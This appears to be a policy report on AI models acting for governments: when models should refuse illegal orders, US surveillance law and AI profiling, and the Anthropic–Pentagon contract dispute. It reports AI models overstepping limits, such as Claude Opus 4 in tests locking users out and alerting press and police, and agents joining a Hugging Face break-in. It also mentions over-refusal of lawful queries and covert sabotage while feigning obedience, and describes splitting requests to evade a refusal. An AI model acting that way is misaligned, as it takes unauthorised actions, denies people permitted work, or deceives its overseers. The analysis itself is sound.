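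Soldiers have a different duty because US military law presumes that orders are lawful. Soldiers who disobey an order they believe is unlawful risk punishment if they are wrong. The presumption doesn't cover a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime. Soldiers can't use obedience as a defence if they knew the order was unlawful, or if a person of ordinary sense would have known. An Israeli court that convicted border police of killing villagers at Kafr Qasim in 1956 wrote that such an order has a black flag flying over it.

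This standard suits models because, like junior soldiers, they often know little about the wider situation. They should usually give an order the benefit of the doubt but refuse when it is obviously illegal. There are civilian precedents too. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critical study of the proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues, explains that the proposal builds on ordinary agency law, under which people who act for others must still obey the law. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, want governments to verify that AI agents will obey the law before giving them official power.

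If a model refuses, the official can still forge the evidence personally or ask a colleague to do it. But any accomplice must then be a human again, who can refuse and whom a court can punish. The government's freedom to act without the model also partly answers the complaint that an unelected machine would be overruling an elected government. A model that pretended to obey and secretly did the work badly would be much harder to justify.

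Reporting leaves the judgment to a person, who can ask questions and look at the file. However, models may report the wrong things to the wrong people. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, Claude Opus 4 sometimes locked users out of systems or emailed the press and police about apparent wrongdoing when testers had given it the tools and told it to act boldly.

Even an authorised overseer would probably receive mostly false alarms, because plainly illegal orders are rare. If a department's agents handled a million tasks a day and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the legitimate ones, the overseer would receive about 1,000 false reports a day. If the agents refused instead of reporting, they would block about 1,000 legitimate tasks a day. A check with the user or a legal adviser would have to remove most of these mistakes.

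Suppliers have already published rules for such cases. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude compares the model to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. It tells Claude not to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, the power remains accountable, and the people seeking it are acting openly. The late 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec bars its models from illegal acts and says they should never facilitate persecution or mass surveillance. Both documents also discourage models from reporting wrongdoing to outsiders on their own initiative.

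The companies can rewrite these rules at any time. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models and states that some specialised models don't fully fit it, so the public can't use it to predict how a version for national security customers would respond. Written rules also don't guarantee that a model will follow them. During the break-in at Hugging Face, some of OpenAI's agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway.

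A department could combine the approaches by having its agents obey by default, openly refuse clearly criminal orders, and send doubtful ones to a government lawyer before acting. Legal review takes time, so it suits an investigation of a journalist better than a missile attack on a ship. It also offers no protection if the lawyer has already secretly approved the abuse.

### Whether a model can judge legality

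Models have become much better at answering legal questions. According to the workshop report by O'Keefe and colleagues, GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in law school exams in 2022, and OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025. But a model can't rely on the facts an official gives it as it can in an exam, because the official can lie. It can't easily check a claim that a judge has approved a search, and it may not know about a secret order that makes an apparently illegal request lawful.

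Wrongly refusing lawful tasks can be dangerous too. The workshop report gives the example of an autonomous weapon that wrongly refuses to attack a lawful target and so endangers the troops relying on it. Models already refuse to answer some questions about lawful conduct because the questions contain words such as "engage".

A model that relies on its own reading of an unclear law may reach conclusions that no court would accept. *Law-Following AI* instead considers having the model predict how a court would rule. The prediction would have to ignore the chance that someone bribes the judge or obtains a pardon, and it wouldn't help much with questions that never reach a court. If every government AI agent followed the latest ruling, a single judge could also change how all of them behave. *Law-Following AI* therefore suggests sending disputes over unclear laws to panels of judges chosen at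 random from around the country.

They leave open whether Congress could require agents to reject a president's own interpretation of the law. If it couldn't, their proposal would offer little protection against another memo like the one on torture.

A model's judgments about what is illegal may also reflect its maker's politics. O'Keefe and colleagues think the law is a more neutral standard than a company's values, and for clear crimes they are probably right. Less clear laws leave more room for bias. A buyer can test for this with pairs of requests that differ only in the political group they target. If a model refuses 30 of 100 requests to investigate environmental protesters, but 10 of the same 100 requests about gun-rights protesters, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

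Limiting refusals to obvious crimes reduces mistakes and the influence of the supplier's politics. Republicans and Democrats disagree about when a president may send troops into a city, but very few in either party would say that officials may forge evidence or murder prisoners. However, the model will then assist with some serious abuses that are arguably legal.

### An order to identify protest organisers

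Suppose 40,000 people march lawfully and peacefully against a war, and a minister in an elected government orders a model to identify the organisers.

Someone who mainly wants to keep democracies ahead might approve of a democracy tracking its critics, especially if a hostile state could be paying for their protest. They might also worry that the tracking makes the democracy more like its rivals. But a country can track its critics and still have the best AI, so the aim of staying ahead doesn't rule it out.

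The marchers' rights count against the order. People are less likely to join a protest if they expect the government to keep a list of who took part. In 1958 the US Supreme Court ruled that Alabama could not force the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, to reveal its members' names, because members had lost jobs and faced violence after their names became public. Some enquiries can still be legitimate, since the police may need to talk to an organiser about the route.

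The order came from an elected government, but it could still weaken elected control, because voters control a government partly by organising against it. If the list frightens people out of organising, officials will be less accountable at the next election. It also matters whether parliament and the courts know about the list and can stop it.

Political neutrality is the easiest test for a model to pass, but it is not enough. A model that identified the organisers of every march, both for and against a war, would be neutral, yet its use could still intimidate everyone. If a minister asked only about the war's opponents, the government's use of the model would be partisan even if the model described them fairly.

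The order isn't obviously criminal, so a model following the soldier's standard probably wouldn't refuse it outright. The organisers may have put their names on a public permit application. The model could ask what the list was for, supply only the contact named on the permit, and record the request. If the minister then asked it to search the organisers' tax records for something that would make them call off the next march, it should refuse.

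A minister who expected a refusal could split the work into separate requests: one for the names of the speakers at the march, another to match names to addresses, and a later one to find unpaid taxes at those addresses. A clerk who handled them all would probably realise their purpose, but a model given each request separately would not. To detect the pattern, the system would have to link the requests, and someone who didn't work for the minister would have to review the record.

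## Domestic surveillance

The minister in the last example wanted the names of a few organisers. A model could compile a file on each of the 40,000 marchers with little extra effort, and in the United States much of the necessary data is already in government databases or for sale.

Mass domestic surveillance means collecting or analysing information about large numbers of people inside a country without a specific reason to suspect each of them. Some AI suppliers forbid it in their terms, but the main US surveillance laws don't define the phrase, so an official and a critic can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether it is happening.

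When police watch someone under a warrant, a judge has agreed that there is good reason to suspect them. Agencies that gather foreign intelligence target people abroad, but they also collect the messages that citizens exchange with those people. An agency can also analyse data it already holds or has bought, without intercepting anything new. That analysis becomes mass domestic surveillance if the data covers much of the population and the agency searches it for people nobody previously suspected.

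### What US law requires

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures". Police usually need a warrant to search a home or listen to a call, and to get one they must show a judge probable cause, meaning facts that make it reasonable to expect to find evidence of a crime.

In the 1970s the Supreme Court ruled that the Fourth Amendment mostly doesn't protect information people give to a business. Police could obtain a customer's bank records, or a list of the numbers someone had dialled, without a warrant. The Court reasoned that customers took the risk that the company would pass this information on. Phone companies now hold far more information, including location records that show where each customer sleeps.

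The court limited the rule in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). The FBI had obtained 127 days of phone location records for a man suspected of several robberies by showing less than probable cause. By five votes to four, the court held that obtaining a week or more of such records is a search that generally requires a warrant. The majority said it was not ruling on techniques used for foreign affairs or national security.

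Government agencies also buy location records. *Testimony of Elizabeth Goitein* (2026), given to the Senate, says agency lawyers apply *Carpenter* only when the government forces a company to hand over data, so they see no need for a warrant when the government buys the data. A 1986 law stops phone and internet companies from giving customer records to the government without a warrant, court order or subpoena. But it doesn't cover most data brokers, so a company can sell the records to a broker, who can then sell them to the FBI.

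Goitein works for the Brennan Center and wants Congress to ban such purchases, but the practice is well documented. The National Security Agency (NSA) has admitted buying records of Americans' internet communications. An official report declassified in 2023 found that the data on sale "includes information on nearly everyone", and that intelligence agencies had not kept track of what they were acquiring.

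Foreign intelligence has separate rules. Congress passed Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008 so that agencies could collect foreigners' messages from US companies without a court order for each person. A special court approves the general categories and procedures once a year, but not the individual targets. Targets cannot be "US persons" (citizens or permanent residents) and must seem to be abroad. There were about 349,823 targets in 2025, up from 291,824 in 2024, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI).

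If a target in Beirut emails a cousin in Ohio, the agency can collect that message too. An analyst may later search the database for the cousin's name without a warrant if the search is reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence. A federal district court ruled that the Constitution requires a warrant for such a search even if the agency collected the messages lawfully, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*. An appeals court heard arguments in the case on 28 April 2026 (ACLU, 2026).

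Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981, governs most intelligence collection outside the United States. No court reviews that collection, and Congress has written few limits on it. An email between two Americans in Chicago may pass through a foreign data centre, where an agency that collects in bulk can pick it up under the order.

### What Congress did about Section 702 in 2026

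Section 702 was due to expire in April 2026. Speaker Mike Johnson spent weeks trying to win over Republicans who wanted stronger privacy rules and whose opposition blocked extensions of five years and 18 months. On 29 April the House voted 235 to 191 for a three-year renewal without a warrant requirement, as KIOS's *House extends a controversial spy tool, but Senate path is unclear* (2026) reports. The bill required a lawyer's approval and a written justification for searches about Americans, and set a penalty of up to five years in prison for deliberate misuse.

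Johnson had also attached a ban on a government digital currency, which Senate leaders would not accept. The two chambers passed a 45-day extension instead. According to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, the Senate refused in June by 52 votes to 47 to take up the House bill. The House then failed to pass another short extension, and Section 702 lapsed on 12 June.

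Collection continued after the lapse. The special court had approved a year of surveillance in March, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that orders already in force remain valid until they expire. The agencies can therefore keep collecting until 17 March 2027. In November the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the amount collected, but he warned that internet companies might stop cooperating.

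Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that leading Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted to renew FISA Section 702 before the new Congress arrived in January. Senator Ron Wyden and other supporters of a warrant rule opposed renewal without major reforms. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), the law was still lapsed in early December, and it was unclear whether negotiators would add a renewal to the annual defence bill.

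If Congress does nothing, agencies will generally need an individual court order, based on probable cause, for each foreigner whose messages they collect inside the United States. They had such orders for about 606 targets in 2025, so they could not get orders for anything close to 350,000. The alternative to individual orders might be less supervision. In June two Republican committee chairmen asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

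### The limit that no statute wrote down

If an analyst needs ten hours to write a full profile of one person, covering work, family, friends, movements, debts and politics, a million profiles would take ten million hours, or about 5,000 working years. Legislators had little reason to forbid profiling on this scale, because no agency had enough staff to do it. East Germany's secret police came closer than most, with about 91,000 full-time employees and many more informants to watch 16 million people.

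Now suppose a model writes a profile in two minutes and the agency runs 1,000 copies of the model. The million profiles would be ready in about 33 hours. If an analyst had to spend six minutes reading each one, that would take 50 working years, so requiring human review would restore only about a hundredth of the old limit. These figures are illustrative, and real times would depend on the data and the model.

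In a 2012 case about a GPS tracker that police had attached to a car, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that the greatest protections of privacy before computers were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical".

Published research suggests that models can do much of this work. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023) tested how well language models could infer facts such as age, income and location from the comments of 520 Reddit users. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and the researchers estimated that the models worked 240 times faster than people, at a hundredth of the cost. However, the correct answers were themselves human judgments, so the test covered only facts that a patient person could also have worked out.

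*Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen et al., 2026) tested whether models could link anonymous accounts to a real identity or to another account. In the most favourable test, the system found 68% of the matches, and 90% of the links it made were correct. The best older method found almost none at that accuracy. The researchers needed accounts whose owners they could verify, such as people who had named themselves elsewhere, so someone who hides carefully would probably be harder to find.

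Neither study used the location records, contacts and purchases that an intelligence agency can combine with what people write. A model with that data would probably do better, but its profiles would still contain many mistakes. If each profile lists eight facts, and each fact independently has an 85% chance of being right, only about 27% of profiles will be entirely right (0.85⁸). And because plotters are rare, most of the people a model flagged as plotters would be innocent.

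These mistakes won't necessarily discourage an agency. A list of 40,000 marchers that is wrong about a quarter of them is useless as evidence in court, but the agency could still use it to choose whose taxes to audit.

### Whether existing law already prevents abuse

Defenders of the present system point out that the law already forbids the worst uses. Agencies may not use Section 702 to target Americans, or to target a foreigner as a pretext for reading a particular American's messages. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts the records agencies may keep on how people exercise their rights to speak and assemble, so it would cover a list of marchers. But the Act has exceptions, including one for authorised law enforcement, and an official could try to describe a large march as a security risk.

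They also say that agencies now follow the rules. The FBI's searches about Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to the government's *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*. FBI director Kash Patel told Congress that the bureau's searches were "over 99 percent compliant".

Stewart Baker, a former NSA general counsel, makes a more basic argument against a warrant rule. He told Congress that once the government has lawfully collected a message for intelligence purposes, it shouldn't need separate permission to look at that message for another reason, especially when terrorism or espionage may be involved (KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026)).

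Warrants also work badly for some searches. In 2025 the NSA revealed the identities of 24,487 US persons or organisations to other agencies that asked for them, nearly twice as many as in 2024. ODNI attributes the increase to a single report on foreign hackers trying to get into critical infrastructure. The government may need to find and warn the victims of such an attack quickly, and it can't show probable cause against them when they have done nothing wrong.

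Officials add that they can't do without the programme. The government says more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it (Michigan Public (2026)), and President Trump credited it with helping US forces in Venezuela and Iran, according to the Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026). If these claims are right, they are a strong case for collecting foreigners' messages, but they have little bearing on whether an agent should be able to look up an American in those messages without a judge's approval.

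Critics reply that analyzing lawfully collected data with a model can intrude on privacy in the way warrants were meant to prevent. A single location record reveals very little, but in *Carpenter* the court was concerned with what 127 days of records reveal together. A model can similarly combine records from dozens of databases that an agency obtained lawfully. With a model and purchased data, an officer can examine everyone's combined records and find a reason afterwards, without first having to give a judge a reason, as a warrant requires.

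More than two dozen advocacy groups told Congress in a November letter that AI makes it "cheaper and easier than ever" to compile and analyse Americans' data (Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*). They also listed past searches of Section 702 data for protesters, journalists, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign.

The FBI's record supports their distrust. From 2018 to 2024 the law required the FBI to get a warrant before it read Americans' messages in certain criminal investigations. According to Goitein, it never got one. She acknowledges that court opinions and an inspector general's report suggest fewer violations since 2024, when Congress tightened the rules.

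Even the recent improvement is uncertain. The American Prospect (2026), citing *The New York Times*, reports that on 17 March 2026 the surveillance court objected to tools that analysts use to process the raw data. The tools reportedly let staff at the FBI, NSA and CIA narrow a broad search to particular people, including Americans, without recording a new search. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* points out that auditors can't review these searches and the annual count omits them. The ruling was still secret in mid-June, so outsiders couldn't tell even roughly how many there were.

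The annual count could also become meaningless without anyone breaking a rule. The law requires agencies to record each search term associated with a US person, such as a name or email address. An analyst could ask a model which people in a set of messages seem angry about the war. The answer might name hundreds of Americans even though the analyst's request included no names.

The defenders have the better case on foreign targets, because there are written reasons, outside reviewers and a court that can stop collection. The critics are more persuasive about bought data, because no judge is involved at any stage and people were protected mostly by the effort it took to read it all.

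### Proposed rules and how to check them

The best-known proposal would require a warrant before an agency searches Section 702 data for information about an American. In April 2024, a House amendment to require this, with exceptions for emergencies, consent and some cyber-attacks, failed on a 212–212 tie. A Senate bill introduced in 2026 contains a similar requirement.

An inspector could check this rule by matching every search for an American to a court order or a listed exception. The paperwork looks manageable. The FBI, NSA, CIA and National Counterterrorism Center used about 15,000 search terms for Americans in 2025. If each required an application that took a lawyer five hours, the work would occupy about 38 lawyers full-time. Delay is a more serious problem than labour, so the breadth of the emergency exception matters a great deal. The rule also would not cover an analyst who asks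 the model about angry people without naming anyone.

A second proposal would stop the government from buying data that it would otherwise need a warrant, court order or subpoena to obtain. In 2024 the House passed a bill that would have done much of this, but the Senate did not pass it. Purchases are easier to check than searches because they leave contracts and invoices that auditors can review. However, a broker could use its own model to build profiles from the data, then sell the agency only the profiles. The ban should therefore cover conclusions about people as well as the records behind them.

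Under this ban, foreign governments and private companies could still buy the same data, leaving US agencies as almost the only ones that couldn't. This is the usual objection to the ban, but a foreign government can't audit or arrest the marchers. The objection is also a reason to restrict the sale of such data to all buyers.

Limits on bulk queries would address the loss of the labour limit more directly. Current proposals mostly concern particular uses. Goitein, for example, wants to end searches of Section 702 data for information on foreigners who apply to travel to the United States. Agencies may run these searches without any suspicion. A general rule might require outside approval for any request that returns information on more than 100 people. Software could enforce this rule, and inspectors could test it by trying to exceed the limit. The system would also have to add up requests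 by user and purpose, in case an official split a search into smaller ones, as the minister might.

All of these rules depend on reliable query logs. The secret ruling suggests that logs are unreliable when they include only what the search tool classifies as a search. It would be safer for the database itself to record every message that a person or a model opens. Inspectors could then compare that record with the search logs. If the database shows 10,000 opened messages and the logged searches account for only 7,000, someone would have to explain the other 3,000. Inspectors could also plant files on invented people whom nobody has a reason to look up, and investigate whenever one is opened.

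A log shows who searched for what, but not whether the stated reason was honest. FBI searches about politicians, journalists and religious leaders more than tripled in 2025, according to a speech in the Congressional Record (GovInfo). Even if each search were fully logged, someone would still have to judge whether it was justified. Models might help, because they reduce the work of reading for auditors too. An audit model could read every justification and pick out the weakest for a person to review.

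Deleting data limits how much agencies can search. They generally keep Section 702 data for at least five years. Goitein proposes destroying it after three unless it is needed for lawsuits or someone has reviewed it and found foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. She estimates that the programme now collects nearly a billion communications a year. Reading them all at 30 seconds each would take over 4,000 working years, so people never look at most of them, and the rule would delete a great deal.

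If a model can count as the reviewer, it could read every message on the day it arrives and label a large share as intelligence, which the agency would then keep indefinitely. A deletion rule written for human readers therefore needs to say who must review the messages. It should also cover anything a model makes from the messages, such as summaries and profiles. Inspectors can check ordinary deletion by searching for a sample of messages that should be gone. Checking is much harder if an agency has trained a model on the data, because nobody can reliably establish that a model no longer contains a particular fact.

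### Bulk interception in European human rights law

In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that states may intercept communications in bulk to protect national security, but only with safeguards at every stage. An independent body must authorise the operation at the start, and the operation must be supervised while it runs and independently reviewed afterwards.

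The British system at issue failed partly because a minister, rather than an independent body, had authorised the interception. Warrant applications also did not describe the kinds of search terms analysts would use, and analysts did not need prior approval for terms linked to a particular person.

The court held that interception intrudes more on privacy at each stage, from collecting messages to selecting and examining them. By that reasoning, having a model examine every message would intrude more than collecting them, and would need stronger safeguards. The judgment doesn't mention frontier models or settle what an agency may do with data from a broker. It doesn't bind the United States, but Britain must follow it when its agencies collect messages that they share with American ones.

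## Whether the supplier may limit lawful military use

A company that supplies an AI model can forbid an agency by contract from using it to analyze purchased data about millions of people, even where the law allows this. Anthropic did so, and also barred the use of its model in fully autonomous weapons. The US Department of Defense responded by excluding the company from its systems. Two federal courts have since ruled on the exclusion under different laws and reached opposite results.

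### The demand for any lawful use

In an AI strategy issued on 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Such a clause lets the government use a model for any purpose the law permits, and the supplier can't add its own limits.

The department had made the same demand of Anthropic in late 2025, when the two began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the negotiations in its August order, and the two sides dispute few of the facts. Anthropic's rules for defence customers were already looser than its public ones and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The company agreed to drop most of its remaining limits but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous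 warfare, both of which had been in its defence terms from the start.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for the limits on surveillance and weapons. He wrote that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and the company also worried that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. On weapons, he thought Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for work where mistakes could be so grave. A better model might therefore remove the need for the weapons limit, but would probably make the surveillance limit more important.

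On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said many other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and indispensable to it.

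Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March Hegseth signed findings against Anthropic under two statutes. On 4 March Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had written the risk assessment behind the designation, emailed Amodei a draft contract with the comment "I think we are very close here."

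### What the other suppliers accepted

Other model-makers accepted the department's standard, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Their terms still differ from one another.

OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic and published parts of the text. The government may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but it may not let them independently direct autonomous weapons where the law, regulations or department policy require human control. After several days of criticism, OpenAI added a term against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses personal data the government has bought.

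Google has not published its contract for classified work. The Information, a technology news site, reported in April 2026 that the contract allows use for any lawful government purpose. It reportedly also states that the model is not intended for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", and that Google has no right to veto lawful operations. xAI's contract isn't public either. Press reports in February said the company had accepted the any-lawful-use standard for classified systems, and they mentioned no exclusions.

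| Supplier | Domestic surveillance | Autonomous weapons | Who mainly decides what the limit means | Technical enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No mass surveillance of Americans | No lethal autonomous warfare | Both parties to the contract, then a court | None on classified networks |
| OpenAI | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including with bought data | None where law or policy requires human control | The government, through its own law and policy | Use only through the cloud, with OpenAI's filters and cleared staff, by its own account |
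| Google (as reported) | Not intended without appropriate oversight | Not intended without appropriate oversight, including for choosing targets | The government | Google adjusts its filters at the government's request |
| xAI (as reported) | Whatever the law allows | Whatever the law allows | The government | None known |

Suppose the department wants to use a model in a drone that finds and attacks vehicles by itself, and senior officials have approved the drone under Directive 3000.09. Anthropic's terms would forbid this. OpenAI's might not, because the directive requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment". Google's terms also use the vague word "appropriate". xAI's reported terms would allow the use as long as the drone was lawful.

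The suppliers' terms would also apply differently if an agency bought location records to identify the 40,000 people at a peaceful march. Anthropic's ban would cover this if identifying 40,000 people counts as "mass" surveillance. OpenAI's added term fits the case more closely because it mentions bought data, but an official could claim that the Americans in the records were not the intended subjects. Under Google's reported wording, the agency could argue that a supervisor's approval was enough oversight.

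OpenAI has said that its contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it signed, so the department couldn't loosen the limits later by rewriting the directive. This protection is useful if it holds, but the policy it preserves already leaves most of the judgment to the department.

OpenAI accepted looser contract wording than Anthropic, but its technical controls are more substantial. If a model runs only in the cloud, nobody can load it onto a drone that must work without a connection, and OpenAI's filters may block some requests. However, a filter that receives only a request for the names linked to a set of phones can't detect whether a judge approved it. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater". He runs a rival company and was angry at the time. Anthropic's own contract had the strictest wording, but the company had almost no means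 of enforcing it and relied on the customer's good faith.

### The case for leaving the choice to the government

Hegseth's argument begins with the question of who should direct the use of force. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defence secretary and cut his budget, but neither can dismiss Anthropic's board. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote in a post quoted by MeriTalk that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company".

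Amodei agrees with the principle, and wrote in February that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. The two sides disagree about whether a contract limit takes any of those decisions away from the department. Officials who buy a model that they may not use in autonomous weapons have accepted that limit, as they did with Claude for about two years. They can also buy a different model for the weapons. Hegseth's remark about his many other vendors therefore weakens his claim that Anthropic wanted to "seize veto power" over operations.

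His claim would be stronger if every capable supplier imposed the same limit, because a few companies could then block a policy that voters had chosen. It is also stronger when a supplier decides case by case. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the department could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to a limit. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but a call during an attack would let an executive decide whether the model took part. Commanders can plan around a fixed ban. A supplier that wants to stay out of operations should therefore state its limits in advance and not offer to waive them by phone.

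The government also argues that commanders can't rely on a tool that may refuse a task. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which supports the Trump administration, filed the only brief on the government's side in the federal appeals court in Washington. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a vendor who can withhold, alter or put conditions on access creates an operational risk even if it means no harm. As an example, the department cited a conversation with another software vendor in which an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. The record doesn't show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability or the operation's morality. Michael identified no attempt by Anthropic to stop that use, and Amodei told the department that the company didn't object to it.

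The best reply is that a contract limit doesn't make a model refuse requests. Anthropic has no way to enforce its two limits on a classified network, so those limits can't stop Claude in the middle of a battle. Refusals come mostly from training, which an any-lawful-use clause doesn't change. OpenAI accepted that standard, yet in tests by FitzGerald and colleagues, the public version of its GPT 5.2 refused far more military questions than Claude 4.5 Sonnet did. A commander who fears refusals should test for them, whatever the contract permits.

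Government lawyers answered that testing has limits too, describing AI models in court as "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department can't evaluate them adequately (Fortune, 2026). Their argument has some truth, but it applies equally to the models that replaced Claude.

### The case for letting the supplier set limits

Anthropic's staff train Claude and study how it fails, so they know some of its weaknesses better than any customer. Amodei told the department in January that he based his proposed limits on the company's understanding of its models and was not second-guessing the military's expertise. That understanding is a reasonable basis for the weapons limit, since no public test shows that a frontier model can reliably identify targets in combat.

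But knowing a product's weaknesses usually justifies warning the buyer rather than forbidding a use. An aircraft manufacturer, for example, states the speed above which a wing may fail, but a pilot trying to escape a missile may decide to exceed it. The department also knows its missions better than Anthropic does and runs its own tests. Anthropic's technical knowledge does little to justify the surveillance limit, because a model that profiles people accurately is at least as troubling as one that makes mistakes.

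The argument for the surveillance limit depends more on the claim that the law lags behind what models can do. The ACLU (2026) and the Center for Democracy & Technology argued in a brief to the appeals court that existing law is inadequate for surveillance with AI.

One objection is that nobody elected Anthropic to fill gaps in the law. If one company may add a limit to protect privacy, another could forbid its model from helping to defend a country its owner dislikes. Laws also change slowly for legitimate reasons, such as disagreement among voters. However, a company's limit covers only its own product, and Congress can still pass a surveillance law that makes the limit unnecessary. Still, an owner could set limits out of personal dislike, which is a good reason for the department to insist on seeing every limit before it buys and to keep more than one supplier.

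Finally, Anthropic can argue that no company has to sell to the military, so it should be able to sell Claude for some purposes and not others. Software and data licences commonly work this way.

The main legal exception is the Defense Production Act, which lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise orders needed for national defence. Hegseth threatened to use it but didn't, and no court has settled whether it could force a company to supply a model without its usual terms. A supplier is also less free to withdraw a product already in use than to refuse to sell it in the first place. Replacing Claude took the department about seven months, and a sudden withdrawal during the war with Iran could have led to deaths. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor, which addresses much of this concern, and a contract could make such help compulsory.

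These arguments support a supplier's right to offer a model with fixed limits that the customer knows in advance, but they don't oblige the customer to buy it. On this basis, Anthropic's limits seem defensible, and so does the department's wish for a different supplier. It is harder to say what else the government may do to a company that refuses its terms.

### Declining to buy, excluding and punishing

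People on both sides often treat three government actions as one. The differences are clearest from the position of another company, such as one that builds radars for the Army and runs its payroll with Claude.

| Action | What happens to the radar company | What the government needs |
|---|---|---|
| Declining to buy Claude | Nothing | Little beyond the ordinary rules on procurement |
| Excluding Anthropic from a supply chain | It can't supply Claude as part of the radar but can keep using it for payroll | A finding that meets the terms of a statute |
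| Punishing Anthropic | It must stop using Claude for payroll too, or lose its Army work | Legal authority for the penalty, a fair procedure and a lawful reason |

Hardly anyone disputes the department's right to decline to buy a model. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the appeals court that the government can simply not buy a model that doesn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). But the government generally may not end a contract just to silence a critic. When Judge Rita Lin asked whether ending a contract to stop criticism of the president would be unconstitutional, the government's lawyer declined to say yes or no.

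The department went further than declining. Its formal findings excluded Anthropic, and Hegseth's announcement of 27 February barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company, which was a punishment in the sense used here. Government lawyers later described narrower effects. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that they told Lin contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the department, and could even use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system unless the department separately told them not to.

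By then, more than 100 of Anthropic's business customers had reacted to the broader threat by contacting the company with doubts. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they stayed in force, would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and several billion dollars in 2026. It made these estimates while seeking a court order.

### Judge Lin's ruling

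On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The designation before her rested on 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which lets the defence secretary exclude a source of technology from national security systems. Congress passed the law in 2010 out of concern about attacks through foreign suppliers. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, no company had been publicly designated under it before. The law defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" will sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions to it or otherwise subvert it.

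Lin held that this definition covers hidden acts, such as planting malicious code, but not a company's open insistence on a contract term. She reasoned that the definition would hardly restrict a secretary if he could call a supplier an adversary for being stubborn or asking awkward questions.

The department had also skipped required steps. The secretary must determine that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available and tell Congress which alternatives he considered. Hegseth stated that none was available, but his six identical letters to congressional committees discussed no alternatives. Department rules also call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, who runs research and engineering, wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He finished it one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the designation.

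The First Amendment forbids the government from retaliating against people or companies for what they say. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

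Lin inferred the motive from the officials' own statements. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the factors that raised the risk. The government answered that it would have taken the same steps against a company that refused the same terms but said nothing publicly. Lin rejected this because the two limits had been in force for years without causing alarm. In that time the department had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and nobody had recorded a supply-chain concern until the dispute became public.

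She also found that the government had violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process, which generally entitles a company to notice and a chance to respond before the government labels it a security risk and bars it from competing for contracts. Anthropic learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued. An earlier hearing could have made a difference, because Michael's main fear was that the company might interfere with a model while it was running, and Anthropic could have explained that it had no access to running models.

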